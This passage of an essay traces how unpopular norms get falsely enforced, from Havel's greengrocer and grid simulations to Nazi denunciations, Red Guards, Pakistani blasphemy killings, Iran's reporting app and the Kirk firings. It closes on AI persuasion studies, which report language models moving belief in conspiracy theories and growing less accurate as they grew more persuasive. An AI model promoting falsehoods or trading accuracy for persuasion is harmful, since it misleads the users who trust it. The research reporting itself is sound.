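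One sign has almost no effect, but thousands of them remind people what everyone else is doing and what they had better do themselves. The greengrocer and other shopkeepers therefore add to the pressure on one another. Havel points out that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign admitting that he was afraid and therefore obedient, but with this slogan he can always ask what is wrong with workers uniting.

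If Havel's greengrocer stops putting up the signs and starts saying what he thinks, he loses his post as manager, earns less in the warehouse, and may see his children shut out of higher education. In Havel's view, most of the people who impose these penalties have no more conviction than the greengrocer had. They act because others expect it, because they want to show their own loyalty, or because this is how people deal with such cases. As Williams puts it in *The Greengrocer's Kin*, society itself does much of the state's policing in this way.

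In Havel's story of the greengrocer, some of the punishment, such as a demotion or a lost university place, comes from institutions that the state controls. The story therefore can't show that false enforcement would survive without a central authority. Havel also assumes that most shopkeepers don't mean what their signs say. He was probably right, but an outsider would have had trouble checking, since sincere and insincere shopkeepers put up the same sign.

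### A few believers among many disbelievers

A simulation avoids both problems, because researchers can leave out the state and decide what everyone believes. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) placed 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Fewer than 1% were true believers, who always obeyed the norm. The rest privately opposed it, with convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38 on a scale where true believers score 1.

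1. Each person counts the neighbours who are pressing others to obey, subtracts those who are pressing others to disobey, and divides by eight. The result is the pressure to obey.
2. A disbeliever obeys if the pressure is greater than the strength of his conviction.
3. He also starts pressing others to obey if the pressure exceeds his conviction by more than 0.125, which represents the cost of enforcing.
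4. Anyone who is acting on his real beliefs multiplies his conviction by the share of neighbours who are acting against those beliefs. If the result is above 0.125, he presses them to change.

At the start, everyone acts on their real beliefs and nobody enforces anything. The table below, derived from these rules, shows how disbelievers respond as more of their neighbours press them to obey.

| Neighbours pressing for obedience (minus those pressing against) | Disbelievers who obey | Disbelievers who also enforce |
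| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 of 8 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 of 8 | 100% | 99% |

Three true believers placed in a row are surrounded by people who disobey, so they enforce the norm. The disbelievers on either side of the middle believer have all three as neighbours, which is enough pressure to make two-thirds of disbelievers start enforcing too. If these two do, the people next to them also have three enforcing neighbours, and the norm spreads outwards across the grid. Once everyone obeys, the believers stop enforcing because they have nobody left to correct, but the disbelievers continue.

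Disbelievers could in principle pressure their neighbours to break the norm, but under the fourth rule a third of them have convictions too weak ever to do so, even if every neighbour obeyed. Centola and colleagues also added as many unbending opponents as true believers, but the norm still spread. When the researchers let people waver at random, it sometimes spread even without true believers.

The third rule matters most here. Centola and colleagues justify it by arguing that people who obey only to fit in worry that others can tell, and that criticising someone else is an easy way to look sincere. Unlike Axelrod's metanorm, this motive does not require anyone to punish those who stay silent.

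### Seeing only one's neighbours

The norm spreads only because people judge by their own neighbourhood. If all 1,000 people can see one another, five believers create a pressure of about 0.005, and even the most easily swayed disbeliever needs more than 0.125 before he will enforce the norm. In that case, the norm does not spread unless believers make up about a third of the population. Five believers scattered at random over the grid also fail to spread it, because a disbeliever with one believer as a neighbour is unlikely to have another. They succeed when they live next to each other, because they make the norm look popular to the people around them.

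A very large number of believers can be less effective at enforcing a norm than a small cluster. If believers make up 90% of a population in which everyone can see everyone else, only 10% of people disobey, and the believers don't bother enforcing the norm against so few. False enforcers don't relax in this way, because they feel more need to prove their sincerity as more people around them enforce the norm.

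Centola and colleagues then replaced some of the ties between neighbours with ties to people chosen at random. Once more than about 1% of the ties were random, false enforcement spread less often and less far, and above 10% it didn't spread at all. A few random ties usually help a rumour or a disease spread, because it needs only one contact to reach a new place. But a disbeliever needs pressure from several people at once before he will enforce the norm, and a single distant acquaintance can't supply that. Distant acquaintances also show him that the norm is less popular elsewhere than on his own street.

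Real neighbours, unlike simulated ones, confide in each other. Centola and colleagues cite a study by Kitts of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, where residents overestimated one another's support for the dietary rules. Residents judged more accurately where the cooperative encouraged close local contact, because people admit to their friends that they eat meat. A close-knit group may therefore protect an unpopular norm only if its members are afraid to be honest even with friends.

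Centola and colleagues also let people in their model who had falsely enforced the norm for a long time come to believe in it, and the norm collapsed. The converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, who then felt free to disobey. By the end, two-thirds of the population was refusing to comply. This result depends heavily on how the model treats converts. The first to convert were the people with the weakest convictions, and their convictions stayed weak after they changed sides, so hardly any of them would enforce the norm out of belief. If converts became zealous, as some do, the norm should last.

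### Criticising dissenters in the laboratory

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) asked whether people behave as the third rule assumes. They invited 52 students to taste three non-alcoholic wines. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and the researchers had added vinegar to wine C.

Each student saw the ratings of four other tasters before giving their own. All four praised A and rated B very poorly, on the whole below the vinegar. A sixth taster then rated A and B the same. The other tasters were computer simulations, though the students didn't know this. Finally, each student graded the other tasters' skill. Half of the students, chosen at random, believed the whole group would see their grades, and the other half believed nobody would.

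Just over half the students went along with the majority and rated B below A. These students graded the dissenter higher than the majority when their grades were secret, but lower when their grades were public. The other students preferred the dissenter either way.

The second experiment used a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a prizewinning Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A is worth 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.73. Students who had joined in the praise gave the lone critic a lower grade than everyone else when they graded in public, but about the same grade when they graded in secret.

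Willer and colleagues inferred the students' private beliefs from these comparisons rather than asking them. Some students who rated B below A may have meant it, since preferences also varied among people who tasted the wines alone. But that wouldn't explain why their opinion of the dissenter depended on who would see it. They may have criticized the dissenter more to please the four people in the majority than to prove their own sincerity, but the dissenter would have faced the same criticism either way.

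A third experiment tested whether criticising a dissenter makes people look sincere. In it, 45 students read about someone who had praised the Sokal passage in public, and guessed how he had rated it in a confidential questionnaire. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 when he had also given a critic of the passage a low mark for competence, and 6.31 when he had marked everyone equally.

Other audiences may be harder to fool. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, argue that people are often aware that an enforcer may be hiding his own deviance, and they ran experiments to find out when this suspicion arises. Where suspicion is common, false enforcement would protect the enforcer less, giving him less reason to take part.

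The students were also under much less pressure than Havel's greengrocer. They were strangers at computers, with nothing to lose by marking someone down. Willer and colleagues expect that false enforcement would be rarer if enforcers had something to lose, which matters because the subway experiments found that few people will confront even a litterer. But they think it might be more common in a group whose approval people depend on. False enforcement also seems to depend on people being unsure of the right answer. In a small pilot study, the majority praised the vinegar wine over the good one, and the students disagreed. People may be more willing to fake a judgement about art, loyalty or heresy than about something they can taste for themselves.

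### Hidden opposition and sudden collapse

Preference falsification means stating in public a view other than the one held in private, because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), used it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. The government seems secure until some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few more people then reveal their dislike, which encourages others, and support for the government can collapse quickly.

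Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before he will. Suppose ten people all privately oppose a norm, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks out whatever the others do. The second then speaks out because one person has, the third because two have, and so on until all ten have spoken.

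If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks out, but nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet nine people who would have spoken now stay silent. An observer who knew how much the average person hated the norm still couldn't predict the outcome. A group in which everyone has a threshold of 1 would also stay silent because nobody would go first, even though its members are far readier to speak on average.

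Collapse may be less a matter of luck than this suggests, because people don't apply their thresholds with perfect consistency. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a small chance of acting too early or holding back too long. In the blocked group of ten, one of their settings would give each of the two people with a threshold of 2 about a 12% chance per round of speaking after only one other person had. If either does, the chain can restart. They found that a little randomness made outcomes easier to predict and could also set off protest in groups where nobody would deliberately go first. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

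In the model, however, someone who speaks out too early can simply fall silent again. Under a harsh regime he might be in prison, and his example might raise everyone else's threshold for speaking out.

False enforcement also makes an order harder to bring down in another way. In Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, a child says that the emperor is naked and the pretence ends, because people had only imagined that others would punish them for honesty. In the grid model the punishment is real, and if all eight of a disbeliever's neighbours are enforcing the norm, four of them can stop and he will almost certainly go on enforcing it. A lone dissenter in such a neighbourhood would change nothing and would come under pressure from all sides. But if six of the eight stopped together, he would probably stop too, which would reduce the pressure on his other neighbours.

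### What Saudi men thought other men thought

People can learn about hidden opposition from a survey, without waiting for someone brave to speak. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it. In 1968, for instance, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied what young married men in Saudi Arabia thought about women working outside the home. Husbands there commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. They brought together 500 men in Riyadh in groups of 30 from the same area, and the average man knew half the others in the room. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for guessing accurately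 how many others in their group had agreed, but about three-quarters of them guessed too low.

The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching app. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. Three to five months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16% compared with 6%) and to have had an interview (about 6% compared with 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of these wives had found work.

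The men might have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in a separate national survey a list of policy positions and asked how many they supported, but not which. By comparing answers to lists with and without women's work, they estimated support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. Men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged other men's views very little, while those who rarely did were far off.

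False beliefs about other men explain only part of the men's reluctance. Among men who had not underestimated support, only 31% chose the app. Being willing to let women work is also a fairly weak form of support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, found much the same misjudgement on the same kind of question, but markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

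The Saudi experiments also didn't measure whether anyone punished men whose wives worked. They show that people can obey a norm because they misjudge what others think, and that accurate information can change what they do. Where neighbours really do punish offenders, a man who learns that they don't believe in the norm may still have good reason to obey it, because the punishment can hurt him just as much. Publishing a survey would help only if it also led the neighbours to stop punishing people.

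### How large a minority has to be

In 2018 Centola and three other researchers reported an experiment in *Science* on how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They put volunteers in online groups and repeatedly paired them up to name a person in a picture. Players earned money when both gave the same name, and each group soon settled on one. The researchers then added people instructed to insist on a different name. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, the others switched to the new name, while smaller minorities generally failed.

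The players had no reason to prefer one name to another and wanted only to match their partners. Someone who switched too early lost a small payment, but nobody shunned him or reported him to his employer. The committed minority were working for the researchers, so they didn't have to fear punishment either. Under a coercive norm, dissenters have to hold out until they make up a quarter of the population, and each may be punished before the next appears.

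A quarter could therefore be far too few to overturn a norm like the greengrocer's, but it could also be more than necessary. The players in the naming game weren't secretly hoping for the other name, whereas a shopkeeper who has hated his sign for years may take it down after seeing only two or three windows without one.

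## Volunteer enforcers in history, with and without a state

Havel's greengrocer risks his job because the state controls the shop. In most well-documented historical cases, too, officials backed the volunteers in some way, so it is hard to tell how much of the enforcement was due to the volunteers' beliefs. The Turkana, who herd cattle in northern Kenya, are an exception.

### Cowards and deserters among the Turkana

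The Turkana, who number about a million, have no police or central government of their own. Even so, hundreds of men from different settlements join together to take cattle from neighbouring peoples. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) covers 88 recent raids. In some, a few men went looking for poorly guarded animals. The larger raids, in which the men expected a battle, involved 315 warriors on average. Each warrior had about a 1% chance of dying and gained 11 cows on average, compared with three in the smaller raids.

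A warrior who hangs back when the fighting starts improves his chances of surviving and leaves the danger to others. His age-mates, men born within four to seven years of one another who herd and raid together, may punish him for it. The punishment ranges from criticism to a group beating and a fine.

To find out why people volunteer to punish others, Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, described imaginary warriors to Turkana adults. They were much more likely to disapprove of a warrior who saw cowardice and did nothing than of one who punished it properly. This disapproval is the metanorm Axelrod proposed, and Turkana society relies on it. They disapproved even more of a warrior who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also thought it wrong to punish without consulting others, or to punish someone who was by custom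 another group's responsibility.

These answers were hypothetical, and each comparison involved between 38 and 70 people. Mathew heard of no real case of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to notice, or that subtler consequences are enough. Her study therefore shows that the Turkana hold the metanorm, but it does not show that they act on it.

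Critics of the 2011 study proposed a simpler explanation for the punishment of cowards. A man who runs away endangers the men beside him, so they are his victims and gain by punishing him. This explains punishment by warriors who were on the raid better than it explains criticism from people at home. Mathew and Boyd also relied on what men told them. According to their *Supporting Information*, Mathew interviewed nomadic herders who were visiting a town, because the risk of raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous for research.

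If the accounts are accurate, a norm replaces central authority here in punishing a grave offence, among hundreds of men at a time. The conditions are unusually favourable because cowardice happens in front of witnesses and the punishers share an interest in preventing it. Custom also already defines the offence and who should deal with it, so nobody has to work out a verdict from a worldview.

Mathew suspects that metanorms like these weaken where officials do the punishing. If she is right, a state that withdrew its police couldn't count on its citizens to take over with the same restraint.

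### Denunciation in Nazi Germany

In the 1990s the historian Robert Gellately described Nazi Germany as a self-policing society. His *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* examined why so many citizens volunteered accusations to the Gestapo, the secret police. Bombing and fires set by the regime destroyed most of the Gestapo's case files, but Times Higher Education's *The Gestapo* reports that about 70,000 survived in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer. Gellately used such files to argue that the Gestapo, which earlier writers had imagined as all-seeing, was understaffed and could function because the public gave it leads.

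Ordinary people could see into places that policemen couldn't. *Judge Thy Neighbor* (Waxman, 2019), a review of a book on denunciation, describes a countess in Silesia who went away in the summer of 1942 and left her radio tuned to the BBC, which was illegal. Her housekeeper, nanny and kitchen maid found out.

The regime also banned friendly relations between Germans and the Polish labourers it had brought into the country. Gellately sampled files on this offence from three regions. According to a University of Oregon summary of his data, voluntary denunciations were the largest single source of cases in almost all of them, and the Gestapo's own observation produced none.

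The historian Eric Johnson, who studied Krefeld and Cologne, estimated a lower share for denunciations. In *Nazi Terror* (1999), he argued that the Gestapo actively hunted Jews and Communists using its own methods and relied on the public mainly for minor offences by ordinary Germans. *The Third Reich*, a chapter critical of the self-policing thesis, agrees with Johnson.

Gellately and Johnson may disagree less than it appears from their figures. A neighbour can see a farmer's wife eating with a Polish labourer, but not a Communist cell that meets in secret. The share of cases that begin with a denunciation therefore depends on which offences a historian samples.

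Even if Gellately's estimates are right, "self-policing" may be the wrong term. Dörner (2001) objects in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation* that the term neglects the regime's part in denunciation. The regime wrote the laws, encouraged people to report offences and decided which reports to act on. The historian Frank McDonough says in History Hit's *How Accurate is the Popular Perception of the Gestapo?* that only about 1% of Germans ever came into contact with the Gestapo, which dismissed most cases. In one case, it decided that a man who might have made anti-German remarks was no threat, because he had made them at home.

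The German public mostly did one of the five jobs that any enforcement system must do, which was noticing offences. Denouncing somebody was also much easier than punishing him. The passengers in the Athens subway kept quiet because a litterer might turn on them, whereas a denouncer wrote a letter and left the confrontation to armed men. The state had solved the second-order free-rider problem by taking over the punishment.

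### What denouncers wanted

Bergemann's *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019) compares denunciation in Nazi Germany, the Spanish Inquisition and seventeenth-century Romanov Russia. He finds that where the authorities rewarded informers or threatened people who kept quiet, people denounced others for gain or to protect themselves. Where the authorities did neither, people often denounced others out of resentment or to pursue a grudge. Bergemann argues that in both situations denunciation helped the authorities control society because it served people's local interests, not because of loyalty or shared ideology.

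Spanish inquisitors often began their work in a town by announcing a period of grace, when heretics could confess, name others and receive a lighter penalty. A convert from Judaism who had kept some of the old customs had to worry about everyone who knew. If his cousin confessed first and named him, it might be too late to ask for leniency. His safest course was to confess at once and name the cousin, even if the two were fond of each other and neither thought the customs wrong.

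In Russia, subjects had to report any words or plans against the tsar. The law code of 1649 threatened death for anyone who knew of treason and kept silent. This was also a metanorm, but the state enforced it.

Private quarrels could also outlast an ideology. In Hungary, two sisters carried on a family feud during the war and then under communism. One denounced the other to the communist political police, and both sides tried to use the war crimes court. At a trial in 1950, the judge acquitted the accused sister and told the family they were all skilled at exploiting the powerful.

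However, the evidence on denouncers' motives is weaker than it looks. Denouncers usually presented themselves as loyal, so historians look for signs of another motive, such as a lawsuit or a divorce. Sincere conviction leaves no such traces, so the files probably make grudges look more common than they were. A person can also have both motives. Someone who hates his neighbour may watch him more closely and honestly believe he is a traitor.

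Even a cynical denouncer needed the official doctrine, because it determined which accusations would work. If he wanted his neighbour's flat, he had to accuse the neighbour of an offence such as listening to foreign broadcasts. His letter was dangerous as long as enough policemen and judges believed in the doctrine and acted on it.

### The Red Guards

The Chinese students who attacked their teachers in 1966 went further than denouncers by doing the punishing themselves. That May, pupils at the middle school attached to Tsinghua University in Beijing began calling themselves Red Guards and promised to defend Mao Zedong against his hidden enemies. Similar groups soon formed across the city. On 5 August, pupils at a girls' school beat their deputy head, Bian Zhongyun, to death.

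Nobody had ordered them to kill her. They had learned from Mao's writings, their lessons and the newspapers that class enemies were trying to bring back capitalism, and they applied this to whatever they came across. The doctrine worked very well for classifying new cases. A temple, a Western hairstyle or a shop with an old-fashioned name could count as an offence.

The state helped in other ways. Mao wrote to the Tsinghua pupils in support on 1 August and appeared before a huge rally of Red Guards on 18 August. A few days later, the leadership forbade the police to suppress the student movement. Official records also listed every family's class background, so the authorities knew who the supposed enemies were. The students had permission to act, though no orders, and they could see that zeal brought praise. A reluctant student risked looking like an enemy himself.

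Within months, Red Guards were fighting one another. All claimed loyalty to Mao and quoted him against their rivals. Children of officials led many early groups, and they held that revolutionaries passed on their virtue by blood. Students from less favoured families disagreed, since this idea would have shut them out.

The sociologist Andrew Walder found in *Fractured Rebellion* (2009) that the factions in Beijing's universities didn't follow these class lines. Party leaders had sent teams of officials to run the campuses in June 1966, and students from similar families had reacted differently. Mao then withdrew the teams and condemned them. Students who had taken a side had to go on defending it, because the losers could expect to be treated as counter-revolutionaries.

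Mao was the only interpreter every faction accepted, but his pronouncements were often too vague to settle their disputes. In January 1967 he told the army to support the left, but each faction claimed to be the left. Local commanders backed different sides, and some factions obtained army weapons.

In July 1968 Mao sent teams of workers into Tsinghua University to stop the fighting, and students killed several of them. Workers and soldiers then took control of the campuses, and the government sent millions of young people to live in the countryside. Walder's later research attributes most of the deaths in the Cultural Revolution to the authorities who restored order rather than to the Red Guards.

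The Red Guards are the clearest case of a shared doctrine leading large numbers of people to punish others personally, but the doctrine kept them acting together for only a few months.

### Blasphemy accusations in Pakistan

In the 1980s, General Zia-ul-Haq's government added offences with harsher penalties to Pakistan's blasphemy laws, including one that made insulting the Prophet Muhammad punishable by death. The Center for Research and Security Studies (CRSS, 2024) in Islamabad found that no Muslim had died in an extrajudicial killing over blasphemy before 1994. The first Muslim victim, Hafiz Sajjad Tariq, was a devout man who belonged to a religious party.

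Killings increased as the law grew stricter, and CRSS links the rise to the harsher laws. If volunteers had only been filling a gap left by the law, they should have become less active. The courts have sentenced people to death for blasphemy, but the state has never executed anyone for it. One plausible explanation is that people learned from the law that blasphemers deserve to die, and some of them then felt that the law was not being carried out.

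The Centre for Social Justice, a Pakistani research group, counted at least 104 killings over blasphemy allegations between 1994 and 2024, including ten in 2024, according to Dawn (2025). It also counted at least 2,793 people charged since 1987. Morning Star News' *Record Number of Blasphemy Cases Recorded in Pakistan* reports that 67 of the dead were Muslims and 26 were Christians, who make up less than 2% of the population. The number of people in prison for blasphemy rose from 11 in 2020 to 767 in July 2024, according to national human rights commission figures cited in IANS's *Minorities in Pakistan face more persecution* (2026).

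Crowds sometimes take a suspect from the police by force. In June 2024, a crowd in Swat attacked the police station holding a man accused of desecrating the Quran, killed him and burned his body, according to India Today NE's *Pakistan man lynched by mob over alleged desecration of Quran*. The police arrested 27 people. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Systemic Persecution of Religious Minorities in Pakistan* (2025) records that in April 2025, supporters of the religious party TLP killed a member of the persecuted Ahmadi religious minority outside a place of worship in Karachi.

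According to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, volunteers in such cases search social media for offenders, and clerics spread the accusation in sermons and messages, sometimes with an opinion that endorses violence. It also says police officers and judges may hesitate to protect the accused because they fear the crowd. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan* adds that the authorities almost never hold the attackers to account.

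Defending an accused person can be dangerous. In 2011 a bodyguard shot dead Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, who had spoken up for a Christian woman on death row and criticised the blasphemy laws. His killing fits Boyd and Richerson's model, in which punishing people who don't punish violators can keep almost any norm in place. The officials who were supposed to restrain the volunteers faced the same pressure as everyone else.

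The people who join a lynch mob probably believe in the norm, but many accusers have other reasons. IANS's *Pakistan* reports that in July 2026, officials told a Senate committee that most of the 333 blasphemy cases in Pakistan's four provinces over the past five years were false. They said the accusations often came from vendettas and family disputes. The figure of 333 can't cover every case, since the Centre for Social Justice counted 344 people newly accused in 2024 alone.

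Some accusers want money. In January 2026, IANS reported the human rights commission's finding that syndicates had entrapped more than 450 people, often by luring them into sharing forbidden material. The commission also found that officials of the federal cybercrime agency had taken part in some cases. Other accusers fake the evidence. The Hans India's *Pakistan* describes doctored screenshots and false witnesses, and reports that a court acquitted six people a lower court had sentenced to death or life in prison.

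A laboratory experiment suggests that profits of this kind damage the norm itself. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid outsiders to punish selfish players, who then contributed less to others than they otherwise would have. An offender can infer from a punishment that people disapprove of what he did when nobody profits from it, but if the punisher is paid, he may conclude only that somebody wanted the money. Alam and Rai found that groups didn't notice this effect and rewarded severe punishment, which made them worse off.

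### Reporting uncovered women in Iran

Iran's government has tried to recruit volunteer enforcers while keeping control of them. The law requires women to cover their hair, and large numbers have refused since the protests of 2022. The government responded in part with a phone app called Nazer. According to UN News (2025), ordinary citizens whom the authorities have vetted can use it to report women without headscarves.

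According to Iran International, the user enters the number plate of the vehicle the woman is in, with the place, date and time. The system then automatically warns the vehicle's owner and threatens to impound it if there are further offences. Users can also report women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

In Iran, volunteers use an app to report headscarf violations. UN investigators call this "state-sponsored vigilantism" and say the government presents it as a civic duty, according to The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations*. The volunteers can't define the offence or set the punishment. The app lets them report a woman or a driver without facing them, which removes the fear that keeps bystanders quiet.

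The app is better evidence that voluntary enforcement had weakened than that it was strong. Belief may explain why some people sign up, but a government with enough willing believers on the streets would have little need for vetting, automatic warnings, drones and cameras. The app also puts pressure on people who may not care about headscarves. A taxi driver who could lose his car becomes an enforcer too, because he has a reason to tell his passenger to cover her hair.

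### Dismissals over remarks about Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025. Within days, people were collecting critical or mocking posts about his death and asking employers to fire those who had written them. Reuters counted more than 600 people whose employers had fired, suspended, disciplined or investigated them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Truthout's *Over 600 Were Fired or Punished as White House Whipped Up* reports that about 350 of the cases involved teachers, academics and university administrators. Activists on the left had earlier used similar methods against people whose remarks they considered racist or sexist.

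Republican officials endorsed the punishments on the principle that people who glorify violence shouldn't hold positions of trust, according to the Reuters summary in Political Wire's *The Charlie Kirk Purge* (2025). Nobody had the authority to decide which posts glorified violence. OPB's *People are losing jobs due to social media posts about Charlie Kirk* (2025) describes an assistant dean in Tennessee who wrote that she had "ZERO sympathy". US Senator Marsha Blackburn publicly demanded her removal, and the university fired her. But Reuters also found a Christian woman who lost her job after calling for prayer and quoting Kirk. She said she had hoped her friends would reconsider their views on gun control.

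Most of the accusers had no power over the people they accused and needed an employer to act. It isn't clear how many employers shared their view. A manager who thought a post was harmless might still dismiss its writer to protect the organisation from angry callers or officials. That would be false enforcement, though the Reuters count doesn't measure how often it happened.

The campaign was not fully decentralised either. Reuters calls it government-backed, and the Trump administration supported it. The campaign differs from the cases in Pakistan and Iran in that no law made the remarks an offence, and the US Constitution protected many of them from punishment by public employers.

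Some of the punishers have since paid settlements, and Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026) counted at least $2 million by May 2026. It cites a free-speech group that knew of 14 First Amendment lawsuits in federal court. One lawyer, who had worked for Iowa's public defender, received $125,000, according to Michigan Public's *After losing jobs for posting about Charlie Kirk* (2026). The First Amendment doesn't restrict private employers, so workers dismissed by companies have much less protection. Michigan Public reports that even those who won money are still dealing with the effects of losing their jobs.

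### How volunteer enforcement goes wrong

In each case, it helps to ask who did which part of the work and what the volunteers got out of it.

| Case | Who defined the offence | Who noticed it | Who punished | What volunteers could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkana | Custom | Fellow warriors | Age-mates | Safer and more successful raids |
| Nazi Germany | The regime | The public and the Gestapo | The state | Victory in a private quarrel |
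| Red Guards | Mao's doctrine, as each faction read it | Students | Students | Praise, and safety from suspicion |
| Pakistan | Law and clerics | Neighbours, online volunteers | Courts and crowds | Religious standing, revenge, money |
| Iran | The state | Vetted citizens, police, cameras | The state | Unclear |
| Kirk remarks | Activists and politicians | Social media users | Employers | Removal of people they thought unfit |

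Only the Turkana did all of this without a central authority. They also restrain punishers more carefully than any of the others, disapproving of a man who punishes alone, too harshly or on a false charge. Most of the other systems went wrong where they lacked this kind of restraint.

False accusations can outnumber true ones even when few people are willing to lie. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten are offenders and three of those are reported. If one in a hundred of the other 990 has an enemy who will invent a charge, there will be about ten false reports, and roughly three-quarters of all accusations will be false. If the number of offenders falls to five and the same proportion is reported, the false share rises to nearly nine in ten. When Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's metanorms game for much longer than he had, enforcement often faded once offences became rare. By contrast,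 a system that runs on accusations can remain just as active, because people still have enemies who will invent charges.

Making accusers share the accused's risk would discourage lies. In Romanov Russia, interrogators could torture the accuser as well as the accused, and according to a proverb, the informer gets the first whipping. But the risk also discourages honest witnesses from coming forward, which is presumably why the Russian state had to threaten them with death for keeping quiet.

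Punishment also tends to escalate when people blame one another for leniency but never for going too far. A Red Guard could safely hit a teacher harder than his classmates did, but if he asked them to stop, he might be attacked next. In such a group, it is safest to be slightly harsher than average, and if everyone tries to be, punishments keep getting harsher. The Turkana avoid this by treating excessive punishment as a worse fault than failing to punish.

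Whether volunteer enforcers split into factions depends on who decides what the norms mean. Germans who informed on their neighbours and Iranians who use the app have had little reason to fight one another over doctrine, since the state decides what counts as an offence. In Pakistan that authority is disputed. EUAA reports that in December 2025 a court in Lahore overruled a religious opinion against a scholar and held that such opinions don't take precedence over the legal process. A crowd that trusts its cleric more than the judge may not accept that ruling. The Red Guards all revered Mao as the interpreter of their doctrine, but he was too ambiguous to keep them united, and China's leaders could stop the fighting only by sending in workers and soldiers.

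## Whether AI systems could supply the shared worldview

Red Guards who disagreed about what Mao meant could not ask him, but anyone can ask a language model about any case and get an answer in seconds. To supply a worldview that people could enforce together, AI systems would have to change what people believe, judge cases nobody has ruled on, and give different people the same judgement. Researchers have good evidence that AI systems can persuade people and some evidence that people accept the systems' judgements, but it is much more doubtful that everyone would get the same judgement.

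### Changing people's opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a summary of the published version, reports 42,357. The larger figure probably counts some people more than once.

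The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them by 9.1. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Repeating the conversation might help less than one would expect. Suppose a model shifts someone's opinion by 10 points every month, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The total shift after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it would level off just below 17. Nobody knows whether real opinions behave like this, and people who use a chatbot every day may have far more than one such conversation a month.

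Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling models to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

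Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so a supplier spreading a single worldview would lose little by giving everyone the same arguments. But rival movements could each have a persuasive chatbot of their own, because persuasive models are easy to make. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

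Experiments during real elections found effects of a similar size. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Lin and colleagues moved participants by about 10 points during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A summary of that research, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. But Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the results would hold in ordinary political life.

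### Persuading people of things that are false

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are better at spreading truth than falsehood. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

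| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, the truth had no clear advantage unless someone built one in. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. The company's earlier GPT-4o had almost always followed the instruction. The beliefs a model will promote therefore depend on its developer's choices, which can change from one model to the next.

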